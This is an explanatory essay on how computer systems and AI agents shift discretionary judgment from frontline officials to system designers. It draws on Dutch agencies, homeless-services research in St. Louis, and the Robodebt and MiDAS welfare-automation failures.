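# Where discretion goes when AI agents replace frontline officials

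## What discretion is and why frontline officials have it

Frontline officials, such as benefit caseworkers, police officers, teachers and tax inspectors, are public employees who deal with individual people and decide their cases. The law specifies much of what they should do, but it does not settle every case. Discretion is the freedom that remains to choose among several permissible decisions. A judgment call is a single choice within a case that either requires discretion or depends on unclear facts, as when an official must decide which of two conflicting documents to believe.

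Government agencies have been moving such choices into computer systems since the 1960s, and AI agents, which use a language model to read a file and act on it, now make some of them. A case that the rules leave open still needs an answer, so the choice passes to the people who design the software, the agent, an employee who checks the agent's work, or the body that hears an appeal. Tracing where the choice goes requires knowing what officials did when they made it.

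### Three things the word covers

In a definition that researchers often quote, the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis wrote in 1969 that an official has discretion wherever the effective limits on the official's power leave a free choice between courses of action, including inaction. By that definition, an unsupervised official has discretion even over things the law forbids. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, found that studies of frontline work use "discretion" for both the freedom that a rule-maker grants and the way officials use it. Statutes show only the freedom granted, so researchers have to watch officials work or study their records to learn how they use it.

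Officials also face different kinds of open question. Legal Action Group's *Issues of judgment*, a British guide to tribunal work, separates finding facts, applying a standard such as reasonableness, and exercising a power. A power is the clearest case because the law explicitly grants a choice. If an office "may" waive a repayment, an official makes no mistake by either waiving it or refusing. A standard such as "reasonable" or "good cause" is vague, so officials must interpret it before they can apply it, and two careful officials may interpret it differently. Facts can be hard to establish even when the law is clear. For example, the income limit may be exact, but the applicant's payslips and bank statements may show different amounts. Many questions involve more than one of these tasks. Whether a couple live in the same household, one of the guide's examples, depends on the combined effect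 of many facts about how they have arranged their lives.

Some lawyers would not count fact-finding as discretion. *A Fresh Look at Agency "Discretion"*, an article in the *Tulane Law Review*, gives the example of a worker who is either seventeen or nineteen. Only one answer is true, so the official has no choice to make, however hard the answer is to find. The argument is sound, and the distinction matters in practice because later evidence can prove a finding of fact wrong, whereas a choice granted to the official can be unwise or unfair without being false. The difference is smaller in daily work, where officials must decide whom to believe before the evidence is complete, usually without a rule that settles the question. Weighing facts therefore takes judgment, even where it is not discretion in the strict sense.

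### Why more rules do not remove it

The standard account of why officials have this freedom comes from the political scientist Lipsky (1980). In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, he argued that these officials, whom he called street-level bureaucrats, make public policy as well as carry it out. They have wide latitude in deciding individual cases, such as whom to arrest or whom to suspend from school. Together, those decisions make up what the agency does, whatever the legislature wrote. If most caseworkers in an office refuse applicants for late paperwork, then that is the policy applicants face.

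Adding rules can increase discretion, because officials with too many rules have to choose which ones to enforce. Lipsky observed that American welfare regulations were encyclopedic and constantly changing, so nobody could expect staff to follow more than the basic eligibility rules. Police officers, similarly, could not make an arrest for every infraction they saw in a working day.

Lipsky gave three reasons why discretion persists. Some situations are too complicated for a set of instructions. Some call for a response to the particular person, because the public wants compassion as well as impartiality. Discretion also supports the worker's self-respect and the client's belief that the worker can help. The first two reasons come from the task, so they would apply to any replacement for the official, including software, while the third mostly concerns the people involved. Lipsky also acknowledged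 that some public jobs, such as traffic duty or handling gun permits, involve little discretion.

*When the State Meets the Street* (Zacka, 2017) describes how quickly frontline workers can face cases their instructions don't cover. Zacka, a political theorist, volunteered for eight months as a receptionist at an American antipoverty agency. On his first day, his instructions covered people with appointments and people who wanted one. Soon a woman came in with a question, someone else had an urgent letter for a case manager, and another visitor wanted to use the photocopier. The office had stopped taking walk-ins that morning, at the start of the season for heating assistance, and he found himself telling an angry father that he was just doing his job. That afternoon, a case manager whose client had not shown up told him to come to her if he thought someone without an appointment needed to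 be seen. No rule defined need, so within hours of starting he had a say in who got help.

Scarce time is the other half of Lipsky's explanation. A legal services lawyer might be responsible for 80 to 100 clients and work actively on about a dozen. One observer of a criminal court found that it disposed of 72 percent of its cases in a minute or less. Officials under that pressure cannot even stop to consider whether more information would be worth the effort of getting it. In Lipsky's view, extra staff do not help for long, because demand for a public service tends to rise until it absorbs the supply. He compared this with the Long Island Expressway, where new lanes attracted more drivers until traffic jammed again. Because time stays scarce, officials invent shortcuts, which at best let them treat large numbers of people fairly and at worst turn into favoritism and stereotyping.

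Computers ease a shortage of time by processing information faster, but they don't make a vague rule any clearer. In 1980, Lipsky thought society was not prepared to leave decisions about people to machines.

### What officials did with it: the Dutch student-grant office

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the Dutch State Student Grants Department worked before it began to mechanize in the mid-1960s. Officials decided whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how much to pay. They had enormous leeway because the ministry regarded a grant more as a favor than as a right, and the same officials were often both generous and arbitrary.

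Most officials knew their students, since the group stayed much the same from year to year. They sometimes telephoned to ask how a student was getting on, or asked the dean about academic progress. When a shopkeeper's accounts were too poor to show what the family earned, an official could estimate the income instead of rejecting the application. The same discretion let officials grant a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Sometimes the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. Superiors had to sign off on decisions, but this was a weak check when they shared the official's assumptions, and the assumption about the car came from a superior.

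These are anecdotes, and Bovens and Zouridis do not count how many students gained or lost. But the anecdotes suggest that personal knowledge of a client could be both useful and harmful. An official who knew a student well could correct for missing paperwork, but could also act on things that should never have affected the decision.

### Measuring discretion in homeless services

Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Discretionary Trees*, examined how often officials depart from routine and whether anyone benefits. They used records of homeless services in St. Louis, Missouri, from 2007 to 2014, and concentrated on emergency shelter and transitional housing. Transitional housing is more intensive and scarcer, and generally does more to keep a household from becoming homeless again. Caseworkers in those years had no scoring formula for deciding who should get which.

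There was no written rule to compare placements against, so the researchers inferred one by fitting short decision trees to the caseworkers' own placements. Each tree was a chain of at most four yes-or-no questions, based on 34 facts about a household, such as age, income and calls to the hotline. The researchers treated a tree's prediction as the routine choice and any placement that differed from it as discretion. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the short trees scored 0.76 for emergency shelter and 0.87 for transitional housing. A much more complex model scored 0.95 and 0.94, which suggests that the departures from routine had patterns of their own and were not arbitrary.

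Caseworkers departed from the routine mostly for less vulnerable households. Households they moved up to transitional housing stood to gain more from the move than randomly chosen households would have, while those they moved down to shelter did not differ significantly from a random group. Both results rely on a model's estimate of what would have happened otherwise, because nobody ran an experiment.

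The same researchers then turned to the question of when caseworkers use discretion. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, treat each departure from the routine as an override that the caseworker spends from a limited budget. (The usual meaning of override is a human decision that departs from what a system proposed. In St. Louis no system proposed anything, and the researchers reconstructed the default afterward.) Suppose that an override today would bring a gain Δ. Let V(τ, k) be the total welfare the caseworker can expect with τ periods and k overrides left. The best policy is to override when the default does not already match the better choice and

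Δ ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1),

that is, when the gain today is at least as large as the value of keeping the override for later. Take two periods and one override, and say that half of all cases offer a gain, which averages 10. Saving the override is then worth 5, so the caseworker should spend it today only on a gain of 5 or more. Multiplying every gain by the same factor does not change how often the caseworker overrides. The shape of the distribution does. Where a few cases offer enormous gains, it pays to wait for them; where gains are much alike, early and routine use makes sense.

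In the St. Louis records for 2008 to 2014, caseworkers overrode the inferred default in 21.3 percent of placements. When 4.4 more households than usual (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker moved a household down to shelter were 19 percent lower. A household's chance of a place in transitional housing seems to have depended partly on how many others had just moved out, which has nothing to do with its own need. The odds of an override were also 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. They were highest in October, when the federal fiscal year begins, although the difference was statistically clear for only a few other months.

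The 21.3 percent figure is uncertain, partly because it depends on the size of the tree, falling from 23.4 percent with two questions to 19.7 percent with six. Some of the overrides may also be errors in the tree, and the researchers cannot estimate how many. The Monday peak could come from staffing, or from households that wait out the weekend and arrive in worse shape. The link with vacancies holds when the tree is changed, but the simpler idea that officials respond to scarcity explains it as well as the model does.

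### An example household

An ordinary file can contain many judgment calls. In one invented case, a mother of two receives food assistance and works shifts that vary. Over the last four weeks she earned $300, $560, nothing and $400. She spent the week without pay in the hospital. Her income report fell due during that stay, and she filed it eleven days after she came home, with a hospital letter confirming the dates. Her program cuts off households that report late without good cause, counts the income a household can reasonably expect, and sets the income limit at $400 a week.

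| Judgment call | What leaves it open |
|---|---|
| Does the hospital stay excuse the late report? | "Good cause" is a vague term |
| Was she still too ill to file during the eleven days at home? | The letter covers only the stay, and the rest is her word |
| Does the week without pay count toward her expected income? | "Reasonably expect" does not say how to treat an unusual week |
| Should the office ask for more evidence or decide on the file? | The rules permit both |
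| If it accepts her excuse, should it restore benefits from the cutoff or from the date of the late report? | The rules grant the office the choice |

The answers affect each other. Her income averages $315 over all four weeks, which is under the limit, but $420 without the hospital week, which is over it. An official who treats that week as exceptional to excuse the late report may feel bound to leave it out of the income average too, and the household then loses its benefits anyway.

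### Three kinds of software

Rule-based automation applies fixed if-then rules to structured data, such as dates and amounts in database fields. It would compare the filing date with the deadline and close the mother's case. The hospital letter would make no difference unless a designer had foreseen such letters and created a field for them. Whoever wrote the software would already have decided what counts as good cause for every household.

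A predictive model learns statistical patterns from past cases and uses them to estimate something about a new one. The decision tree that Pokharel and colleagues fitted to the St. Louis placements is a small example. For the food-assistance file, a model might estimate how likely the mother is to have under-reported her income, or how caseworkers usually decided similar cases. It produces a score or category from the facts in its data, and a person or another rule has to determine what happens for each result.

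An AI agent reads the case, chooses its own steps and acts through software tools. It could read the hospital letter, look up her earlier reports, write to her about the eleven days, recalculate her income and enter a decision. It would either answer the questions in the table itself or pass them to a person. Its designers need not have answered those questions in advance, and the agent may answer them differently for the next household.

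## How computers moved decisions from caseworkers to system designers

Officials at the Dutch student-grant office once knew their students personally, but after 1986 the office employed almost nobody who judged individual applications. Bovens and Zouridis used its history to argue that computers had shifted discretion from the officials who handle cases to system designers. The term "system designers" covers everyone who turns law and policy into software, including programmers, legal staff, data analysts and outside vendors. Later research on automation in government often starts from this argument and either extends or disputes it.

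### How the student-grant office automated

In the mid-1960s, the office installed its first computers, which stored information about students and printed decisions that officials had already made. The computers took over more tasks over the next two decades. According to Bovens and Zouridis, automating any step forces an organization to standardize the steps before it.

Standardizing decision letters leads an office to standardize its assessments, and then the evidence it collects. To print letters from a template, the office needs a fixed set of outcomes, so officials have to assess each application in a way that leads to one of them. A standard assessment relies on the same facts every time, so the office knows what to ask and can collect the answers on a form. An official then has little reason to telephone a student's dean, because the form has no space for the dean's answer.

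As the grant system expanded, the growing number of applicants gave the office another reason to formalize its work. By the early 1980s, the computer was proposing decisions. Officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposals.

A new Student Finance Act set detailed rules for assessing applications in 1986, and the office became an independent agency called the Informatiseringsbank. Its clerks typed students' forms into the computer, which decided each application and printed the decision without further input. A person assessed an application only if the student filed a formal objection, and the agency kept a few officials of the old kind to do this.

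Around 1996, the agency reorganized again. Students were complaining in large numbers, and employees had what amounted to conveyor-belt jobs. Grant schemes ran on different computer systems, so the same person could appear in several. In the new design, students entered their own data, which made the typists unnecessary too. The system took income data from the tax authorities and personal data from the municipalities.

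### Traffic fines

Traffic enforcement changed much more suddenly. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could give a warning or write a ticket, depending partly on the impression the driver made. If the driver didn't pay, a public prosecutor reviewed the case and could propose a higher or lower fine or drop the case. A judge had the final say. The police and the prosecutors had computerized their records since the late 1970s, but they still judged cases much as before.

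In 1990, the Netherlands moved ordinary traffic offenses from criminal law to administrative law and introduced a large information system. A roadside camera photographed the license plate, police clerks entered the data, and computers at a new collection agency, the CJIB, used it to issue a fine. No official considered the circumstances unless the driver appealed. Driving 15 kilometers an hour over the limit cost a fixed amount, whatever the reason. At first, the agency didn't even print its telephone number on the penalty notice, because it did not expect to deal with the public.

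Under the old system, a prosecutor might lower the fine of a driver who could show that a traffic sign had been missing. Bovens and Zouridis report that the new law no longer allowed this. The example complicates their argument, because the legislature abolished the choice rather than passing it to system designers. The 1986 grant law also removed choices from officials. Both times, new legislation and new software arrived close together, so these cases can't show how much of the change came from the computers.

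The law and the software probably influenced each other. Bovens and Zouridis argue that computerized agencies come under pressure to make their rules more formal, and formal rules make the next computer system easier to build. Denmark has a policy of drafting legislation so that agencies can automate it. Justesen's *Fra skøn til algoritme*, which draws on interviews with 36 Danish public managers, found that such laws typically replaced a caseworker's judgment with a decision based on an algorithm. The people who draft these laws therefore do part of the system designer's work.

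### Three types of agency

Bovens and Zouridis describe the change as a move through three types of agency. In a street-level bureaucracy, the kind Lipsky studied, officials decide cases and computers at most keep the records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, staff work through a computer that assesses the case. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides routine cases and staff build and maintain the software.

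| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use of computers | Recording data | Assessing cases | Running the whole process and communicating with the public |
| Human role in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Most important staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Rules | Open, with ample discretion | Detailed, with little discretion | Detailed, with no discretion in carrying them out |
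| Boundaries with other agencies | Strict | Strict | Fluid, with data passing between them |

The "none" in the table applies to routine cases. Besides managers and designers, a system-level agency still employs help-desk staff and lawyers to handle complaints and objections.

The middle column, the screen-level agency, covers very different jobs, from officials who could reject the computer's proposal to clerks who typed in forms and had no say. Bovens and Zouridis suspected that this half-automated arrangement might be the worst of the three. They cite Groothuis and Svensson (2000), who found that the legal quality of decisions rose sharply when expert systems (software that applies legal rules to a case) supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where these systems covered only part of the decision, because civil servants relied on them too heavily.

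### What designers decide

Some legal rules leave a designer almost nothing to decide. *Digitaal disciplineren anno 2026* (Lokin, 2026), an inaugural lecture on lawmaking and digital government, gives the example of a benefit that only adults may receive. The software compares the applicant's date of birth with the application date or another date the law specifies.

But to automate the food-assistance case, a designer would have to turn a vague term, "reasonably expect," into a calculation. If the software averages all four weeks, the mother stays under the income limit. If it skips weeks without pay, she goes over the limit and loses her benefits. Either formula will apply to every household that has a week without pay, including those for whom such a week is not unusual.

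Designers also choose definitions and decide which databases to connect. When a grant office takes income data from the tax authorities, both agencies need to define "income" the same way, and a change to suit one of them can affect who qualifies at the other. A designer can also get the law wrong. The programmers of the Dutch student-finance system built in an interpretation of the travel-expense rules that an administrative court later rejected.

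Because such choices determine who gets what, Bovens and Zouridis call designers the new equivalent of street-level bureaucrats. Lipsky had called frontline officials policy makers for the same reason. The comparison is useful but imperfect, as Bovens and Zouridis partly acknowledge when they describe system design as a form of legislation. Designers make decisions for people who have not yet applied, whereas officials decide after seeing the person. An official who finds a rule too harsh for one family may be able to treat that family differently the same day. An agency can soften a rule in its software only by redesigning the system, as *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) points out.

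That rigidity also has advantages. The software cannot look out of the window to see whether a student came by car, and it treats students with the same data alike. But students with the same data may have very different lives. Bovens and Zouridis therefore warn of a new kind of arbitrary decision, caused by ignoring relevant circumstances rather than by an official's personal likes and dislikes.

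### Who the designers are now

In 2002, "designers" mostly meant the teams that built large systems. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) found that design work had since spread to other people. After several expensive failures and a parliamentary inquiry, Dutch agencies became warier of very large software projects and turned to frequent small changes. One agency, the CJIB, housed a group of developers in a separate building near its main operations and gave them freedom to think of new applications. They regularly brought management proposals for small changes. Although they had no formal authority to make decisions, in practice they steered much of the software's development.

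Data analysts had also gained influence. The patterns they find in an agency's records can determine whose tax return gets an extra check, who goes through a "green lane" with little scrutiny, and which unpaid fines are worth a debt collector's time. The choice of cases to investigate often has no direct basis in a statute. Lokin explains that it comes from an agency's enforcement policy, and that people choose the data and indicators a model uses even when it learns from past cases.

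Formally, ministers and senior managers still approve each new application or link between databases. Whether they have real control depends on how well they understand the proposals. Zouridis and colleagues say that researchers need to study much more closely how managers and technical staff deal with each other in this process. Until they do, the claim that designers hold the discretion rests more on analysis of the designers' position than on observation of how they use that discretion.

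### Where the account applies

Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to "decision factories", large agencies that handle thousands of individual cases under a legal framework. They left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

Automation also depends on how the law is written. A rule with an if-then structure, such as a fixed fine for a given speed, translates easily into software. Laws that only list the interests an official must weigh are much harder to program. Automation is easier in legal cultures that value certainty and equal treatment, because their statutes tend to spell out the criteria and the exceptions.

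Size and centralization help too, since a single system can then replace many people who do similar work. Even then, in the authors' view, an agency will move to the system level only if legal experts and system designers form a dominant coalition, backed by managers who care about efficiency. The change therefore depends on people inside the agency, and it may not happen where they lack the power or interest to bring it about.

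### Child benefits and tax returns

Zouridis and colleagues used two larger Dutch systems, which van Eck had studied in 2015 and 2016, to test how far the change had gone. One belongs to the Social Insurance Bank, which pays child benefit. When parents register a birth with their municipality, their data go to the bank, whose system prepares an application for the parents to check. In 2014, the scheme had just under two million claimants, and a computer decided 77 percent of applications. Later decisions are almost entirely automatic until the child turns 18. For instance, the amount changes when the child turns 6 or 12, but parents don't receive the decision behind the change unless they ask for it.

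The remaining 23 percent went to staff. Some of these applications carried a fraud-risk flag. Others involved another country, such as a birth abroad, and the databases lacked the necessary information. *Automated Administrative Chain Decisions & Legal Protection* (van Eck, 2019), a summary of van Eck's doctoral thesis, adds cases too uncommon to justify new software. A "hard case" in these agencies is therefore one the computer can't easily process, often because of data or cost. Staff may receive a foreign birth certificate that requires no difficult judgment, while the computer processes an application that fits the form perfectly but requires a difficult judgment nobody notices.

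The tax system works on a larger scale. Employers' payroll software calculates the tax on wages and sends the figures to the authorities, who use them to pre-fill each person's return. Taxpayers check the return, correct it if necessary and sign it digitally. A computer decided about 90 percent of the 11 million returns submitted each year. Fraud-risk rules set aside the remaining 1.1 million or so for tax officials, but officials did not examine all of them. Van Eck found that the tax administration made a further selection, based mostly on fraud risk.

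Officials with discretion still did part of the work of assessing taxes for small and medium-sized businesses, but an algorithm determined which cases they saw. Even an official who uses good judgment on every file they receive has no influence over a mistaken decision that the software never flagged.

These percentages measure how many decisions a computer made, not how much discretion officials lost. Many child-benefit applications may never have needed a judgment call, since the main facts are that a child exists and is under 18. Automating such a case saves work without taking a choice from anyone. To measure the loss of discretion, researchers would need to know how often officials had to use judgment before the software arrived, and the Dutch studies don't measure this.

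### How one agency's decision becomes another's data

A tax decision also establishes a person's official income, which goes into a national database. Other agencies use this figure to decide on means-tested benefits, and sometimes the law requires them to. About 3.5 million people pay tax on their wages without having to file a return, and their income goes into the database directly. Similarly, families must receive child benefit to qualify for a means-tested supplement from another agency, so if the Social Insurance Bank refuses them child benefit, they are refused the supplement too.

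When designers connect the systems in such a chain, they decide that the earlier finding suits the later purpose, so no caseworker needs to make that decision. Zouridis and colleagues found that agencies reused data even without a shared definition, as long as the meaning was approximately the same. The receiving agency usually added the data to its own records without checking their content and relied on citizens to report errors.

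Corrections pass along the chain of agencies less easily than the original data. When a Dutch court annuls a decision, the law treats it as if it had never existed. But some of the systems could not delete the coded entry recording the decision, so staff could only add a note that it was wrong. Van Eck found that agencies further along the chain could be reluctant to revise their own past decisions because they feared unforeseen effects in their systems.

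She also had trouble finding out what rules the software applied. The Social Insurance Bank did not provide its decision rules, and the part of the tax system's rules that she examined was not in a form she could audit. According to Zouridis and colleagues, even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the software, which agencies had been extending for years. Knops (2018), then a Dutch state secretary, agreed in a reply to parliament that these linked decisions were complex and depended on experts from several disciplines. An agency may therefore apply an interpretation of the law that none of its current staff chose or can identify. Caseworkers in such an agency no longer make the decision, but it is hard to say that any particular designer does.

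### What staff still decide

Automated calculations depend on what people enter. Suppose the mother's caseworker has to type her expected weekly income into a single field. The caseworker could enter the average with or without the unpaid week, and the software would apply the income limit correctly to either number. The caseworker would still make the choice that decides the case, but the file would show only the number. Zouridis and colleagues accept that officials in complex areas of law can still steer outcomes this way.

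Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), summarized in the same chapter, concluded from two Dutch cases that frontline staff kept room to interpret rules and choose between options. In their view, computers had hidden discretion rather than moved it. Legal advisers, managers and policy staff used to deal with caseworkers in person and could hear how caseworkers reached decisions. Computers replaced many of these contacts with reports, work instructions and management information systems. A manager can see from a report how many cases were completed without learning what was difficult about them. In another Dutch study, Koopmans-van Berlo and de Bruijn (2004) found that inspectors lost some freedom to information technology but behaved strategically to protect the rest.

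These findings show that caseworkers still have some discretion, and designers may also have gained some. One group can gain discretion without the other losing it. A designer decides which fields exist and what the software does with them, and an official may still decide what goes into a field. The official has less discretion when data come directly from another agency, as in the tax system.

*Automation and discretion* (de Boer and Raaphorst, 2021) reports a survey of 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority. The hypothesis was that inspectors who worked with automated decision support would feel they had less discretion, and that this would make them stricter about rules and less responsive to other people's views. These inspectors did report less discretion and did enforce more strictly, but they also paid more attention to the opinions of others, such as fellow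 inspectors. The loss of perceived discretion did not explain either change. The paper concludes that there was no evidence for the theory that automation curtails discretion. That seems too strong, since the inspectors did feel more constrained, even though this feeling did not explain the changes in their work. The survey also measured only perceived discretion, which may differ from the freedom inspectors had.

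In *Digital Discretion Acceptance and Impact in Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Busch (2019) found that judges in a Norwegian district court and caseworkers in a tax office responded to software in ways that ranged from compliance to defiance, and some adapted it to their own purposes. Busch also surveyed 125 frontline workers and found that professional identity was the strongest predictor of how important they thought discretion was, ahead of the complexity of their decisions. Officials who say their work requires human judgment may be right, but their answer also reflects how they see themselves.

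### What the research reviews found

*Digital Discretion* (Busch and Henriksen, 2018), the broadest early review, covered 44 articles published between 1998 and January 2017. Busch and Henriksen define digital discretion as the use of computerized routines and analyses to influence or replace human judgment. They concluded that street-level bureaucracy was shrinking and that more agencies employed "digital bureaucrats," who operate computers instead of meeting clients. They thought this could strengthen ethical and democratic values, such as impartiality and transparency, while weakening professional values and the relationship with clients.

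The evidence for those conclusions is less clear-cut. Université Laval's *La discrétion numérique*, a French summary of the review, reports that computers reduce mistakes and favoritism, but also that cutting officials' discretion seems to lower the quality of services without achieving aims such as preventing errors. Officials sometimes invented workarounds when a system was too inflexible for a client's situation. Digital discretion spread only under conditions that many public services find hard to meet, including clear rules and structured data. The summary also warns that the findings are hard to generalize because there were few empirical studies.

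More recent work describes several changes at once. *Automating street-level discretion* (Northcott, 2025) reviews studies in which technology removed face-to-face contact, standardized procedures and let superiors monitor staff more closely. It also gave staff more information and support for their decisions, and they found ways to resist standardization. *Data Discretion* draws on interviews with municipal employees in a large northeastern American city in 2021, during a public health crisis. The employees still exercised discretion, but often over what data to collect and how to use them. They used data to change services quickly and to argue inside the government for underserved groups. These employees were doing some of the work that the 2002 account assigns to designers.

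The St. Louis placements that Pokharel and colleagues analyzed are a poor test of whether computers moved decisions from caseworkers to system designers, because no software proposed decisions to those caseworkers.

Differences between agencies explain much of the disagreement. *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, which reviews 21 empirical studies from 2020 to 2025, finds that the effect of automation depends on how a sector made decisions before it automated. In *Street-Level Bureaucratic Responses to Government Technology*, a master's thesis based on a systematic review, Luo (2024) calls the move from street level to system level largely theoretical, with limited empirical support. Luo also considers this move easier for large executive agencies than for organizations that rely heavily on human judgment. The original authors set a similar limit.

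Both kinds of agency exist in the Netherlands in 2026. Lokin describes large national agencies, such as the tax administration, whose systems make hundreds of thousands of decisions without human involvement. She considers it impossible to do this work manually because there are too many detailed rules and they apply to too many people. In a municipality, an official may still prepare a decision personally, using a digital case system that organizes the work and retrieves the data.

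## Four welfare systems that fixed a judgment in software

Software applies a designer's rule to everyone whose data fit, so a bad rule can cost thousands of people money before an official reads any of their files. This happened in the 2010s in Australia, Michigan, Arkansas and the Netherlands, although the Dutch agency relied on its staff and the courts as much as on software.

These systems became famous because they failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often automation goes wrong. But judges and inquiries made the agencies disclose who had chosen the rules. Van Eck often could not find this out for Dutch systems in normal use.

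| System | Judgment officials used to make | What replaced it | Who chose the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Does a mismatch between tax and benefit records mean that someone was overpaid? | A formula that spread income evenly over the year | Officials in the Department of Human Services, with the Cabinet's approval |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Did a claimant mislead the agency on purpose? | Fixed rules applied to a questionnaire | The state unemployment agency, with advice from a consulting firm |
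| Attendant care, Arkansas | How many hours of help does a disabled person need? | An algorithm that sorted people into groups | The state Department of Human Services |
| Childcare benefit, the Netherlands | How much should a parent repay when some paperwork is missing, and whose claim needs a check? | An all-or-nothing repayment rule and a risk model | The tax administration, with the support of the highest administrative court |

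### Robodebt: what a person earned in a given fortnight

Australia's Department of Human Services had compared people's declared earnings with their tax records for years before Robodebt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces much of the overview from the Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, that investigated the scheme. Under the old routine, the department picked about 20,000 files a year with large discrepancies. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to supply detailed payment records before the department could claim a debt.

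The officer needed those details because Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns each fortnight, and a yearly tax figure doesn't show when the money came in. Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, skipped the inquiry. The software took the income an employer had reported to the tax office and divided it evenly over the employment period the employer had given, often the whole year. It treated the result as the person's real fortnightly income unless the person proved otherwise.

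An invented example shows the error. A woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefits. She correctly reports that she has no income. Her benefit ignores the first $150 of fortnightly income and falls by half of anything above that. The software sees $13,000 for the year and calculates:

13,000 ÷ 26 = 500 of assumed income per fortnight

(500 − 150) ÷ 2 = 175 of assumed overpayment per fortnight

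175 × 13 = 2,275

The department now demands $2,275 from someone who owes nothing.

Suppose another woman earned a steady $500 every fortnight and hid it while on benefits. Her tax record would be identical, and she really would owe $2,275. Officials could tell the two women apart with a payslip or a phone call, but not from the yearly total. Averaging was therefore reasonable when officials had other evidence of steady earnings. Before Robodebt they used it rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement, according to the Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Averaging works badly for people with irregular jobs. Students are especially exposed, according to Austaxpolicy, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

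The idea came from the department's compliance branch, whose managers were under pressure to pursue more cases. In 2014, staff there wrongly read a provision as a general permission to use averaging, though it allowed averaging only in a few specified circumstances. The same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which had the expertise in social security law, warned that averaging might not be consistent with that law. When the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with manual calculations, just over 95 percent differed.

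In February 2015, social services minister Scott Morrison agreed that officials should develop the proposal. The document he signed noted that the proposal would need new legislation. The version that went to the Cabinet left out averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. Ministers who didn't know the history could not have recognized what they were approving.

The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The designers deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters, and managers told compliance officers to send people to the website. In trials, only about 40 percent of recipients had made contact, so the department could expect to average the income of most of the others by default. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through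 the online system.

Recipients who did respond had to reconstruct their earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some of their former employers had closed. In a submission to the commission, the Allens Hub (2023), a technology law center at the University of New South Wales, said recipients had no effective access to a human decision maker.

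A few people reached a tribunal, where several members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but continued to average everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it was about to settle a case in the Federal Court.

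The Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) puts the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected roughly A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Although the debts had no legal basis, some of the people did owe money, and the settlement has a category for those whose recalculated debt was at least as large as the amount collected. In June 2026, the court approved compensation and costs of up to A$548.5 million, on top of A$112 million from an earlier settlement. People who developed a psychiatric illness after a death to which a Robodebt contributed can also claim.

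### MiDAS: whether a false statement was deliberate

Someone who receives too much unemployment benefit may have made a mistake or lied. Michigan can impose a penalty of up to four times the overpayment for a lie, so an official has to judge what the claimant intended. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began automating this judgment with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS.

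In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, federal judge Lawson described how MiDAS worked. The system looked for discrepancies between employers' records and what claimants had reported, and issued a questionnaire when it found one. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 by mail. If they missed the deadline, the system recorded that they had knowingly misled the agency, though no part of it could assess intent. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same result, even when the claimant denied having given false information on purpose.

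Silence was especially poor evidence of intent because many claimants had no reason to expect a letter. MiDAS went back six years, so it sent questionnaires to people who had long since stopped receiving benefits. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted in an earlier opinion that some questionnaires went to dormant online accounts and that the forms did not explain why the agency was suspicious.

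The agency wrote the rules, which it called logic trees, and a software company, FAST Enterprises, coded them. Beforehand, the consulting firm CSG Government Solutions had studied the agency's fraud work and reported that staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the consequences too punitive. CSG advised the agency to reverse this culture and proposed a questionnaire with fewer answers that would clear a claimant. It also recommended that the agency spread earnings over time when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied good information, as Australia later did.

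But CSG wanted an examiner to review each decision the system proposed, and a manager to approve any override. Examiners would have found it easier to agree with the system than to disagree, but they would have looked at each case. CSG also wanted the form to state clearly that it concerned fraud. The agency automated the decisions anyway, and its new form didn't even tell claimants that failing to answer would result in a fraud finding.

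Kristen Mendyk's file shows what the system left out. Between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., MiDAS moved her cases from pending to closed within seconds. The agency then billed her $32,748 for an overpayment of $9,355. She accepted that she had reported the wrong amount but maintained that it was a mistake, which was exactly the question an official should have considered. (She later signed a settlement admitting fraud and agreeing to pay $6,793.70, so nobody ever tested her account.)

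Examiners handled some of the cases themselves, but they used the same logic trees, so an employee's name in the file doesn't mean that anyone judged what the claimant intended.

Even a prompt appeal might not get a person to review the case before the state took money. Grant Bauserman, the lead plaintiff in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (Supreme Court of Michigan, 2022), received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested before the deadline. The state's hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which seized his tax refund the following June. When the agency finally reviewed the information he had submitted, it found that he had been eligible and withdrew the accusation, almost ten months after making it.

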